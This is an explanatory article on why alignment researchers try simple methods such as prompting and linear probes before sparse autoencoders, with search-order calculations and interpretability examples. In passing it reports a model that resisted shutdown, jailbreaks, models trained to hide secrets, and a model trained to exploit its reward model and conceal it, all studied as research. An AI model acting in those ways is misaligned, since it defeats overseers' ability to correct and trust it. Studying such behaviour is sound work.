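# Trying simple methods first in AI alignment research

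## What it means to try the simple thing first

The simple-first norm is the widespread expectation in AI alignment research that researchers try the simplest plausible methods on a problem before building or using an elaborate one. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of it now consists of experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these experiments can start with a quick, simple method, such as rewording the model's input text, fitting a small classifier to the numbers inside the model, or training it a little further on examples. Often there is also a more elaborate method, which may take months and which many researchers find more interesting.

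A researcher in the first weeks of a fellowship might want to detect harmful requests to a chat model. A few users ask for help with cybercrime or hate speech, and some of them add a jailbreak, text that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The researcher has a copy of the model and a few thousand example requests, and could simply ask a language model whether each request is harmful. The researcher could also train a linear probe, a very small classifier, to detect harm from the chat model's internal numbers, or train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that tries to break those numbers down into concepts a person can recognise. Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on this task, and in a March 2025 research update Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that linear probes had beaten SAEs at it.

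### The basic methods

Prompting changes a model's behaviour only through its input text. The researcher writes an instruction, pastes in a request and reads the verdict. This takes no training, and labelled examples are used only to check the answers. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez recommends starting with ten to a hundred messages in an ordinary chat window and rewriting the instruction after each kind of mistake. He adds that a single message sent from a phone can sometimes remove a good deal of uncertainty. Few-shot prompting adds worked examples to the text, in this case a few requests paired with the right verdicts. *Alignment and control* (2025) notes that this needs no additional training either.

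Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and anyone can read it where the provider shows it. In the detection task, it might include a remark that the request looks dangerous. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, described it to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as a scratchpad, because training rewards reasoning that helps a model reach good answers, not reasoning that honestly records how it got there. The text tends to be informative on hard problems, where the model needs the scratchpad, but on easy ones the model could write almost anything. Recognising a harmful request is often easy, so a chain of thought that never mentions harm proves little about whether the model noticed it.

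A researcher testing a detector also needs varied harmful requests, which a model can write. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. It requires a usable scoring model and N times as much generated text, but no training. Perez considers an N of eight acceptable and a hundred great.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are demonstrations, each pairing an input with the output the researcher wants, such as a request with the correct verdict. Good demonstrations of longer answers take a lot of work to produce, because writing an ideal answer is usually harder than judging one. *Sam Marks's Shortform* describes a mistake Marks sees in almost every project he supervises. People train the model on the whole chat transcript, so it also learns to produce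 the user's messages, when they should count only the model's own responses towards the training loss. A disappointing first run may therefore be due to a mistake in the code rather than a flaw in the idea.

Reinforcement learning replaces demonstrations with a score. A person, a program or another model scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Perez treats it as a last resort because the experiments take longer, use more compute and need more complicated code.

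The remaining methods work on the model's internals. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe takes one such list, x, and returns a probability that the request is harmful:

p = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights as long as x, and w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The number b is added to the result, and the sigmoid function σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 on the requests labelled harmful and close to 0 on the others. In Gemma 2 9B, the open Google model in the DeepMind study, x has 3,584 entries, so the probe has 3,585 adjustable numbers and an ordinary computer can fit it quickly. Before fitting the probe, the researcher has to collect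 labels, run the model over the examples to record its activations, and decide which layer and which token to read. Nanda's account of jailbreaks gives some reason to expect the probe to work. On this account, a jailbroken model still represents a request as harmful, but the jailbreak stops this information from leading to a refusal.

The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far x extends along it. A steering vector is a direction that the researcher adds to or subtracts from the activations to change what the model does. A common way to find one is to run the model on a few dozen texts that show a trait and a few dozen that show its opposite, average the activations of each group, and take the difference. The researcher then has to tune how strongly to apply it. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether its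 Claude Sonnet model notices that it is being evaluated, where simple steering of this kind worked better than complex methods.

A sparse autoencoder starts from the same activations and uses no labels. It has two halves. The encoder turns x into a much longer list f, whose entries are the latents, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(E x + a)

x̂ = D f + c

E and D are large tables of weights, a and c are lists of offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

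‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the information lost in passing through the SAE. S(f) is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the number of active latents or, in some versions, with the sum of their values. λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the designer will give up for sparsity. Researchers hope that each latent, active on only a small share of text, matches one human concept. One SAE that Smith and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 latents and roughly 940 million adjustable numbers, compared with the probe's 3,585.

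The latents still have no names after training, so the researcher has to find one that is active on harmful requests, read the texts that activate it and guess what it represents. There may be no single latent for harm. But an SAE can find a concept that nobody had thought to look for, whereas a probe finds only the property its labels describe. SAEs require a lot of resources up front. Nanda recalled that Gemma Scope, his team's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, took about 20 petabytes of storage.

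Researchers also sort methods by the access they need. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its chain of thought. White-box methods also use the internals, but they can still be simple. A linear probe, for example, takes very little time and compute. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but a researcher can do it through a provider's service without seeing them, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by the DeepMind team, classes standard machine learning as black-box. The times below are rough estimates for one person who already has the data and some programming experience.

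| Method | Access | What a first attempt needs | Time to a first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Black-box | An instruction, some requests to check it on | Minutes |
| Few-shot prompting | Black-box | A handful of worked examples | Under an hour |
| Reading the chain of thought | Black-box | A model whose reasoning is visible | Under an hour |
| Best-of-N sampling | Black-box | A scoring model, N times the generation | Hours |
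| Supervised fine-tuning | Weights or a provider's service | Hundreds of demonstrations or more | A day or two |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights or a provider's service | A reliable score, more compute and code | Days to weeks |
| Linear probe | White-box | Labelled examples, recorded activations | Hours |
| Steering vector | White-box | A few dozen contrasting texts | Hours |
| SAE, downloaded | White-box | A published SAE for the same model | About a day |
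| SAE, trained from scratch | White-box | Activations from a very large body of text, much compute | Weeks |

### An order, a comparison and a stopping rule

"Try the simple thing first" can stand for three separate demands, and people often run them together.

In the plainest sense, trying the simple thing first means trying simpler methods before more complex ones. For example, a researcher writes a prompt, then fits a probe, and turns to a sparse autoencoder only if both fall short. Perez lists methods in the order to try them, and he allows a reader to skip a step only for a very strong reason. The DeepMind team's version, which it calls method minimalism, also saves complex methods until the baselines have failed. A baseline is a simpler method run on the same task for comparison.

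A duty to report a comparison applies to the finished paper, where anyone proposing an SAE detector has to give a probe's score alongside the detector's. Interpretability research has not always done this well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) points out that several promising SAE results each came from a single example studied in detail, with baselines of varying rigour, and it calls for strong baselines on practical tasks. For the related problem of steering a model's output, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH* because no existing benchmark compared the competing proposals directly. The results of such comparisons can also change as methods improve. The full title of *Steering LLMs?* (2026) asserts that SAEs can outperform simple baselines after all.

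A researcher can meet the duty to report simple baselines without having tried them first. Someone who spends four months on an SAE, fits a probe in the final week and publishes both scores has written an honest paper. If the probe wins, readers learn something useful, but the researcher has learned it four months late. Another researcher may start with a prompt and a probe, find both mediocre, build the SAE and then leave the early attempts out of the write-up because they seemed too trivial to mention. That researcher worked in the right order, but nobody else can tell whether the SAE was worth the extra work.

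Trying the simple thing first also means deciding when to stop. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a project on why a model had resisted being shut down. His team began by talking to the model and reading its chain of thought, found that this explained the behaviour, and ended the project there. He called this slightly embarrassing for the more sophisticated techniques. Without a stopping rule, a researcher with the same result might have gone on to use the SAE anyway. Stopping rules can also cover failure, for instance by setting a date by which the project has to show progress or end.

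Strictly speaking, the simple-first norm is only the demand about order, but that order is hard to follow without the other two demands. A researcher who plans to move on only if the probe falls short has to measure the probe and decide what performance would be enough, which depends on the use. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless request in a hundred is good enough for sorting a research dataset, but on a service with ten million harmless requests a day it would raise 100,000 false alarms daily.

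### Two meanings of "simple"

A method can be simple because a first attempt takes little time, money and code, or because it relies on few assumptions built in by hand. Often a method is simple in only one of these senses.

A list of forbidden words is the easiest detector to build. It takes ten minutes and consists entirely of human guesses about which words signal harm. Large-scale reinforcement learning is nearly the opposite. It is expensive, and the designer supplies a score and leaves the model to find a way to reach it. SAEs are harder to place. In one respect they require fewer assumptions than a probe, because the designer doesn't specify which concepts to find, while a probe's labels define "harmful" in advance. But the design of an SAE requires each concept to be a direction in activation space that matters on a small fraction of text and hardly at all elsewhere. Nanda calls the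 step from interpretable concepts to sparse ones a weird logical leap, made because sparsity has a precise mathematical definition that training can optimise.

The norm is to start with the method that takes the least effort, so which method comes first depends on what the researcher already has. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of attribution graphs, which show how parts of a model contribute to an output. These graphs depend on networks that are laborious to train, but the essay argues that a team that already has the networks should treat the graphs as a standard tool. Gemma Scope similarly reduced the work of using SAEs on Gemma 2, because researchers can now download them. By contrast, a researcher who can reach a model only through its chat window cannot fit even the smallest probe to it.

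A method that is quick to try may still be expensive to use. Nanda stresses that monitoring has to be cheap, since a monitor that costs as much to run as Gemini, Google's model, doubles the budget. Asking a second large model to read every request is the fastest detector to test, but it could cost about that much. A probe takes longer to set up but then costs almost nothing to run, because the model computes the activations anyway. So the researcher in the example might well start with a prompt, find that it works, and still deploy the probe.

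### Who gives the advice, and to whom

Most of the published advice comes from people who supervise others. Perez wrote his tips for his own collaborators, especially those new to research, and limits them to highly experimental work on language models. He explicitly excludes interpretability, though he thinks the workflow can still illustrate how to prioritise experiments there. Nanda gives the advice as head of the DeepMind team and as a mentor to about eight scholars every six months through MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers.

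The DeepMind essay addresses interpretability researchers in companies and universities, and its authors say they too have a bias towards "fancy" techniques. They expect easy methods to help even more outside the large AI companies, where researchers have less compute and engineering support. Anthropic applies a version of the idea to its whole staff. Its *Shape how AI meets the world* lists "Do the simple thing that works" among the company's values, and explains it as looking for the simplest solution and iterating from there.

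## Why cheap tests should usually come first

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez takes the main argument for his tips from another machine-learning researcher, Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt's *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018) treats a project as a series of actions, each of which takes an uncertain amount of time and returns some information. The researcher should pick the actions that reduce uncertainty fastest. Perez estimates that careful use of quick tests can yield ten times as much information per hour, or more.

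### Finding the failure early

Steinhardt mostly writes about projects with several parts that must all succeed, such as a proof that rests on a chain of intermediate results. He used to do the easy parts first, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the plan, along with most of his earlier work. It is better to start with the parts that are likely to fail and quick to try. These aren't always the parts people call hardest, because a task can also be called hard when it just takes a long time. A short step that nobody has tried should therefore come before a long calculation that the researcher has done many times.

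He gives the example of a project that needs both an easy task, which takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one, which takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If the researcher learns whether a task has failed only after finishing it, doing the easy task first saves an average of 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes, because one time in ten it fails and the hard task can be skipped. Doing the hard task first saves an average of 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes. The easy task should therefore go first, although the order would reverse if the hard task took only two hours.

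In a second version, a failure can come to light at any moment during a task. A task that takes time t and succeeds with probability p then has a failure rate of

λ = −ln(p) / t

and the task with the highest rate goes first. The easy task's rate is about 0.0035 per minute and the hard task's about 0.0038, so the hard one now narrowly wins. Steinhardt says that both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong, and that in practice he can only sort tasks into rough bands of probability. Close calls like this one matter little anyway, because the two orders cost almost the same. If one task takes twelve hours with a 90% chance of success and another takes two hours with a 65% chance, both calculations put the short, doubtful task first by a wide margin.

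Often the researcher can do better still by running a quick check on every part before finishing any of them, which Steinhardt calls de-risking. Before building a large dataset, for example, he would download a few thousand examples and read some by hand. He also recommends measuring a ceiling, the best result a system could reach if one difficult component worked perfectly. Someone who wants a detector to choose which conversations human reviewers read could first give the reviewers conversations selected using the correct labels. If those don't help the reviewers, a real detector won't either. A baseline sets the minimum a method should reach, and Steinhardt warns that complicated methods often fall below it.

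Before working this way, Steinhardt made little progress for over a year. Afterwards he finished a project every four months on average, though he acknowledges that he had changed other things too.

### Trying methods until one works

The simple-first norm usually applies to a different kind of problem, in which the researcher needs only one of several methods to work. For example, a prompt, a probe and an SAE are alternative ways to detect harmful requests. It makes sense to look for an early success here, whereas Steinhardt was looking for an early failure.

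Let each method i cost cᵢ days and succeed with probability pᵢ, and assume for now that one method's failure has no bearing on the others. The researcher pays for a method only if all the earlier ones have failed, so the expected cost is

E = c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)c₃ + …

To find the cheapest order, take any two neighbours in the list, A and B, and swap them. Nothing before them changes. Nothing after them changes either, because the researcher reaches the later methods only if both A and B fail. With A first, the pair costs c_A + (1 − p_A)c_B, and with B first it costs c_B + (1 − p_B)c_A. The first sum is smaller exactly when

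p_A / c_A > p_B / c_B

Of two neighbouring methods on the list, the one with the higher chance of success per day should go first, and swapping neighbours until none are out of order gives the best order for the whole list. Barnett and Cohen state this rule in *A Wrinkle on Satisficing Search Problems* and cite earlier work by Herbert Simon and Joseph Kadane. They note that each method's ratio of chance of success to days depends only on that method, so a researcher can add a new one to the list without reordering the rest.

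The same swap also simplifies Steinhardt's problem. One can sort the parts by their chance of failure per hour instead of comparing every possible order, which he thought would be necessary with many parts, at least when failures show up only at the end of a task.

In the following invented example, a researcher has three candidate methods for the detector. The last two columns show the expected days spent on each method, first if the researcher tries them in the order listed, then if the researcher tries the elaborate method first, prompting second and the probe last.

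| Method | Days needed | Chance of success | Chance per day | Expected days, cheap first | Expected days, elaborate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Linear probe | 3 | 30% | 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Elaborate method | 60 | 60% | 0.01 | 29.4 | 60.0 |
| Total | | | | 32.5 | 61.2 |

The chance that something works is about 80% in either order, but starting with the quick methods takes roughly half as long on average. Both quick methods fail 49% of the time, in which case the researcher has lost four days before starting a 60-day project.

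The probabilities are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong to change the order. A one-day prompt is worth trying before this elaborate method if it has more than a 1% chance of working, and a three-day probe is worth trying first if its chance is above 3%.

### When the ratio misleads

The rule treats every success as equally valuable, but an SAE that reveals a kind of harm nobody had thought to label may be worth much more than a prompt that catches the familiar kinds. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) shows how to choose what to try first when the rewards differ. In its example, a firm can develop a safe technology that will save it either 55 or 100, or a risky one that has a 20% chance of saving it 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The safe technology is cheaper, faster and better on average. Even so, starting with the risky one has a slightly higher expected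 value (56.3 against 55.9), because the firm can stop if it succeeds and can still develop the safe one if it fails.

Weitzman gives each option a reservation price. This is the value of a result already in hand at which the searcher would be indifferent between stopping and trying the option. For a method that either yields a reward R or nothing, and ignoring interest, it is

z = R − c / p

and the highest price goes first. When all the rewards are equal, this reduces to the ratio rule. Suppose instead that a success with either cheap method is worth 40 days of the researcher's work and a success with the elaborate method is worth 200. The prices are then about 37 for prompting, 30 for the probe and 100 for the elaborate method, which should go first.

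Even in this case, a researcher who tries the prompt first loses only 0.6 of a day on average. Stopping because the prompt worked would be a much bigger mistake, since that success is worth 40 days, while going on to the elaborate method has an expected value of 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 40 − 60 = 76 days.

After two quick tests fail, the right choice is sometimes to give up. The elaborate method takes 60 days and works 60% of the time, so it takes an average of 100 days of work per success. If a detector is worth less than that, building the elaborate method is not justified. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* gives a similar result for an object hidden in one of several boxes. If the reward is the same in every box, the best strategy is either to search a box with the highest chance of success relative to the effort of searching it, or to stop.

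Real methods also tend to fail together. If the labels are wrong, the prompt, the probe and the SAE will all score badly. Steinhardt once spent months on different approaches to a problem before he saw that they were all failing for the same reason, though he could have worked this out from his data within a couple of weeks. Barnett and Cohen say no general optimal order exists once the methods depend on each other.

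This dependence can strengthen the case for starting with quick methods. Suppose that after two quick methods fail, the elaborate method's chance of success falls from 60% to 20%. The expected work per success rises to 300 days, and the researcher learns this after only four days of work. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, people should open such informative boxes earlier, but he found no simple rule for when to open them.

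A false success does more damage than a failure, because the researcher stops looking. If one in three of the apparent successes with a prompt or a probe is false, a search that starts with them ends on a false result 17% of the time. The researcher can guard against this by checking each apparent success again on fresh data. If that check takes two days and catches every false success, prompting takes 8 days per real success and the probe takes 18, both far less than the elaborate method's 100. However, no check on today's models can show that a detector will work on later ones.

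Some knowledge comes only from attempting the elaborate method. Training an SAE may produce tools that speed up the next five projects, and the ratio doesn't count that benefit. Steinhardt sees a trade-off in when to build tools, since building them early gives people more use out of them, but waiting helps them know what they need. Some evidence from other fields also suggests that attempts provide valuable information. *Exploit or Explore?* simulates what structural biology labs would have produced without exploring, and finds that their output and citations would have dropped substantially.

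The researcher doesn't have to commit to all 60 days at once, though. If a five-day pilot could reveal whether the elaborate method would work, its expected time would fall to 5 + 0.6 × 55 = 38 days, or about 63 days per success, but the quicker methods would still go first.

### Learning from failure, or trying something else

A comment under Perez's guide questions how well Steinhardt's approach suits deep learning. The commenter thinks that abstract ideas in deep learning are hard, perhaps impossible, to falsify, and that failing to get one idea to work teaches little that generalises. The commenter therefore suggests trying many distinct approaches to find one deep insight that does generalise, and recommends the concept of velocity, which Michael Bernstein teaches to research students at Stanford.

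Bernstein observes in *Velocity in Research* that nearly every project has a "swamp", a long period in which nothing seems to work. Progress is a poor measure of a researcher during that period. A better measure is velocity, which is how much ground the researcher covers in a given time. A student who tries many creative ideas in a week and sees them all fail has made little progress but has high velocity. To achieve high velocity, the student picks the biggest open question, works out what is essential to answering it, and fakes or ignores everything else. In one of Bernstein's projects, the group needed to know whether an algorithm for organising teams could learn quickly enough to be useful, so they simulated teams with roughly plausible numbers before connecting the algorithm to real teams.

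Liu and Gillespie's *Velocity in Research*, a later version of the same lecture, adds a machine-learning example. A student wants to know whether a model would learn better representations from video, and after two weeks is still downloading the videos. Liu and Gillespie advise first changing the model to accept two images and testing it with blank ones. This soon shows whether the code runs, though only real video can show whether the representations improve.

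Steinhardt would agree with much of the comment. He writes that when an experiment fails, the researcher may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to implement the idea. An SAE detector can fail because it uses the wrong layer or was trained with a poor setting, and its score alone won't show which. Steinhardt responds by finding out why the attempt failed, so that he can rule out everything else that would fail for the same reason. In mathematics, one counterexample can rule out a whole family of proofs. A neural network's bad score seldom rules out so much, so the commenter's doubt has some force.

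Bernstein is more optimistic than the comment suggests. He prefers velocity to progress partly because he thinks people learn a lot from their failures.

The disagreement has little effect on the order of methods, because the researcher starts with the quick test either way. If researchers learn little about other approaches from a failed attempt, the attempts are close to independent, as the ratio rule requires. If they do learn something, a quick test gets them that information with little effort. The two sides differ over whether to spend the next day diagnosing the failed probe or trying a distinct approach, and yet another rewording of the same prompt hardly counts as distinct.

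They also differ over when to leave a project. Bernstein warns students against abandoning one after being stuck for a week, because they will get stuck on the next one too. A commenter on Perez's guide makes an exception for language model research, arguing that the field moves so quickly and has so many easy open questions that a stuck researcher should usually work on something else.

In an interview about how he chooses projects, Perez similarly recommends heavy experimentation only when experiments are quick and informative. He would tell someone working on attacks against image models to read more first, since researchers have already made many of the easier discoveries there. He also thinks heavy experimentation suits conceptual work less well, because people first need to be clear about what they want to demonstrate.

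### What coding agents change

All of these calculations depend on how much effort and computing time each method takes. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, have been changing those amounts. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who used to check whether a question was worth pursuing by building something rough himself or asking a student to run a short test. Now he gives the question to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gets a first answer with almost no human effort and a few days of computing time. He says that nobody yet knows how this will affect research in the long run.

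If agents shorten every method by the same factor, the best order stays the same but matters less. If all three methods took a tenth of the time, starting with the quicker ones would save about three days instead of 29. The order changes only if agents speed up the elaborate method much more than the others. In the example, it would come before the probe if it took less than six days, and before the prompt if it took less than two.

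Coding agents could reduce the time advantage of prompting over methods that mostly take programming work, since prompting requires little code to begin with. This is less likely for a method like training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from scratch, which also needs a lot of computing. An agent can write the training code in an afternoon, but the training run takes as long as before.

Willison comes closest to saying that the old reasoning no longer holds now that code takes less effort to write. He writes that coding agents "change that equation entirely" because trying something and failing now takes so much less effort. But he is discussing small automation projects, where the programmer has to decide whether to build anything. For a researcher choosing between methods, the same drop in effort also makes quick tests easier to justify.

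Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly automating the technical work in alignment research, and that the main bottleneck is now judgement. Someone still has to turn a vague worry into a precise question and decide whether the question captures the worry. He does not expect AI to replace people at this within 18 months. Consistent with this, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

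BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells newcomers in a 30-hour research sprint to leave all the coding to agents and spend their time learning which experiments are worth running.

If human judgement is the scarce resource, the time a method takes has to include the time a person needs to understand and check its results. This probably favours simple methods, because a person can read a prompt in a minute, while an SAE has thousands of latents to interpret. Suppose an agent builds the elaborate method in two days and the researcher needs another ten to check whether it works. At a 60% chance of success, that is 20 days per success, compared with about 3 for the prompt and 10 for the probe.

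Agents also make it easier to try several methods at once, which Bernstein already recommends as a way to avoid fixating on one idea. If the methods take as long as originally assumed, a team that started all three on the same day and stopped as soon as one worked would finish in about 30 days on average, instead of 32.5. It would use about 34 days of work in total, barely more than someone who tried the methods one by one. But this holds only if the team drops the elaborate method on the day the prompt works.

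## What alignment researchers took from machine-learning practice and the bitter lesson

Machine-learning engineers had written down their own advice to start simple by the late 2010s. They argued that a simple model makes mistakes easier to find and helps an engineer tell which change caused an improvement, and did not base the advice on expected days of work. Around the same time, Richard Sutton argued that the best AI methods are those with little human knowledge built in. Unlike the engineers' advice, his argument mostly doesn't support trying quick methods first.

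### Simple models make bugs visible

*A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), by AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, starts from the observation that networks fail silently. A badly configured network usually trains anyway and works slightly worse, whereas ordinary software often stops with an error message. For example, a programmer who mirrors some images to get more training data may forget to mirror the labels. The network can still score fairly well by learning to recognise the mirrored images and mirror its predictions for them, so nobody notices the mistake.

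Before building a neural network, Karpathy spends hours reading through thousands of examples. He then builds the whole pipeline, from loading the data to scoring the results, around a model too simple to get wrong, such as a linear classifier. Next he runs checks whose answers he knows in advance. An untrained classifier with n classes should start with a loss of −log(1/n), so a probe that labels requests harmful or harmless should start at about 0.69. A model should also be able to memorise two examples perfectly, and if it can't, there is a bug.

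Another check replaces every input with zeros. If nine in ten requests in a dataset are harmless, a probe trained only on zeros can still reach 90% accuracy by always answering "harmless", so a probe that reaches 91% with the real activations has learned very little from them.

Karpathy looks for a better model only after these checks, and he copies the simplest architecture that worked in the most closely related paper. He adds new inputs one at a time and confirms that each brings the improvement he expected. If he added several at once, a helpful one could hide the damage from a faulty one.

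Martin Zinkevich recommends an even simpler starting point in *Rules of Machine Learning* (2017), a guide to practice at Google. His first rule is that a team shouldn't be afraid to launch a product without machine learning. To filter spam, for example, the team can block publishers who have sent spam before. He estimates that if machine learning would improve a product by 100%, a simple rule like this would improve it by 50%. Once the rules become complicated, he advises switching to a trained model, which is easier to maintain.

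That model should be simple too, because many early problems come from the system around it. Google's app store once relied on a data table that had been out of date for six months, and refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. With a few simple inputs, an engineer can check that each one reaches the model and gets a sensible weight. Zinkevich also prefers models whose outputs are probabilities, because they are easier to check. Something is wrong, for example, if a detector gives a group of requests an average 20% chance of being harmful and half of them turn out to be harmful.

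He would postpone using any inputs that a neural network has learned, though he admits this might be controversial. Training such a network can end at a different solution each time, which makes it hard to tell a real improvement from luck. If two runs of the same SAE detector score 88% and 91%, a new version that scores 90% could be better, worse or no different. With a small penalty on large weights, a linear probe has a single best solution, so repeated runs on the same data give the same score.

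Neither guide is mainly about saving effort. Karpathy warns that a "fast and furious" approach to training networks doesn't work, and he uses a simple model to test the pipeline before moving to a much larger one. Zinkevich is closer to the simple-first norm. He would add complexity only when simple tricks run out, and would choose a simple rule over a sophisticated algorithm if the rule did better on every measure.

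Karpathy's reasoning supports fitting a linear probe even if the probe has no chance of solving the problem, in which case the calculation of expected days gives no reason to fit one. The probe can expose faults in the labels, the recorded activations and the scoring code before an SAE depends on them. A prompt tests less because it doesn't use the recorded activations.

### What Sutton claimed

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, singles out search and learning because both seem to keep improving with more computation.

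Sutton attributes the bitter lesson to computation getting steadily cheaper. Researchers tend to treat the amount they have as fixed, so they improve a system by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but over slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge often makes the system less able to use it.

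In 1997 a computer used massive search to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence agency DARPA, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning has since moved speech recognition further from built-in knowledge. Computer vision researchers used to design systems that looked for edges or cylinders. Modern networks perform much better with only a few built-in ideas, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image.

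Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are too complex to describe simply, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover this complexity. But he is writing about building intelligent systems, and someone who inspects one needs a description that a person can understand.

### Few assumptions do not make a method cheap

Sutton's lesson favours methods with few built-in assumptions, however many resources they require. He calls the chess search that beat Kasparov simpler than rival approaches, though it needed special hardware and software. Large-scale reinforcement learning fits his lesson almost perfectly, yet Perez puts it last in his list of methods for alignment researchers.

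Sutton is also writing about a longer time scale than a fellow's three-month project. He writes that built-in human knowledge "always helps in the short term", so by his account a list of forbidden words or a carefully written instruction might be just what helps a fellow build a detector in that time. Zinkevich is advising on the first version of a product, while Sutton is describing what works best in the long run, so Zinkevich's preference for hand-chosen inputs over learned ones doesn't necessarily contradict Sutton.

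A researcher could even use Sutton's essay to argue against trying simple methods first. A linear probe improves little with more computation, so someone who takes the essay seriously might skip the probe and spend the whole budget on a large training run. The best answer, from the engineering guides, is to fit the probe anyway as a check on the data.

Sutton's argument suggests that methods such as prompting will improve without further effort from the researcher. The same prompt usually works better with a stronger model, and an AI company pays to train that model. A hand-designed analysis of one model's internals may have to be redone for the next. Someone who tried prompting a year ago and gave up therefore has a reason to try again before building anything elaborate. Sutton also recalls that the chess researchers "were not good losers" and warns that researchers become attached to the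 approach they have invested in.

### Training a model to read activations

In interpretability, reasoning like Sutton's counts against sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because their design assumes sparsity. Another option is to train a language model to read the activations and describe them in English. In an exchange that Marks reposted under the DeepMind team's SAE results, one researcher preferred the term "interpreter models" because it describes the goal without specifying a method.

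Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The researcher records activations from that model, inserts them at placeholder tokens in the oracle's input, and adds a question, such as whether the original text was positive. At each placeholder, the oracle's own activation h changes to

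h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the recorded activation. The added vector always has the same length as h, so the oracle can take activations from different layers without further adjustment.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations, a task that needs no labels and can use any text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, and 90 for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

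The main tests used models that conceal information. In a version of the game Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. When a model was secretly following a coded instruction, the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It also beat the earlier white-box methods on a third secret, the user's gender. A black-box trick still did best on one of the three tests. It writes the opening of a user message, such as "The secret is", and lets the model finish it.

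In a fourth test, an AI agent had to work out what kind of bad advice a model had learned to give. The oracle matched a specialised method that needed about 100 trial runs to tune, and both did slightly better than black-box approaches.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried training on SAE latents, but the results were too mixed to justify the extra complexity. In a small experiment, they found that simple prompting already worked well for detecting hallucinations, which are facts a model makes up.

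To train an oracle on questions, researchers need to know the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed most of this requirement. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like an SAE, except that a short English text replaces the list of latents. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z. A second model, the reconstructor R, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

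‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by supervised training and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that produces a closer reconstruction. Untrained copies of the target model wrote nonsense when given activations, so the team first fine-tuned both halves on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They measured reconstruction on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this fine-tuning and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

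Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In the Russian case, the NLA texts described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply began. The team then found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the model scoring its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help in any setting. When agents had only the pretraining data, which included invented documents about the flaws, text search was enough. They often found these documents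 almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. Agents with access to all the training data tended to search the wrong part of it, and the NLA did help them.

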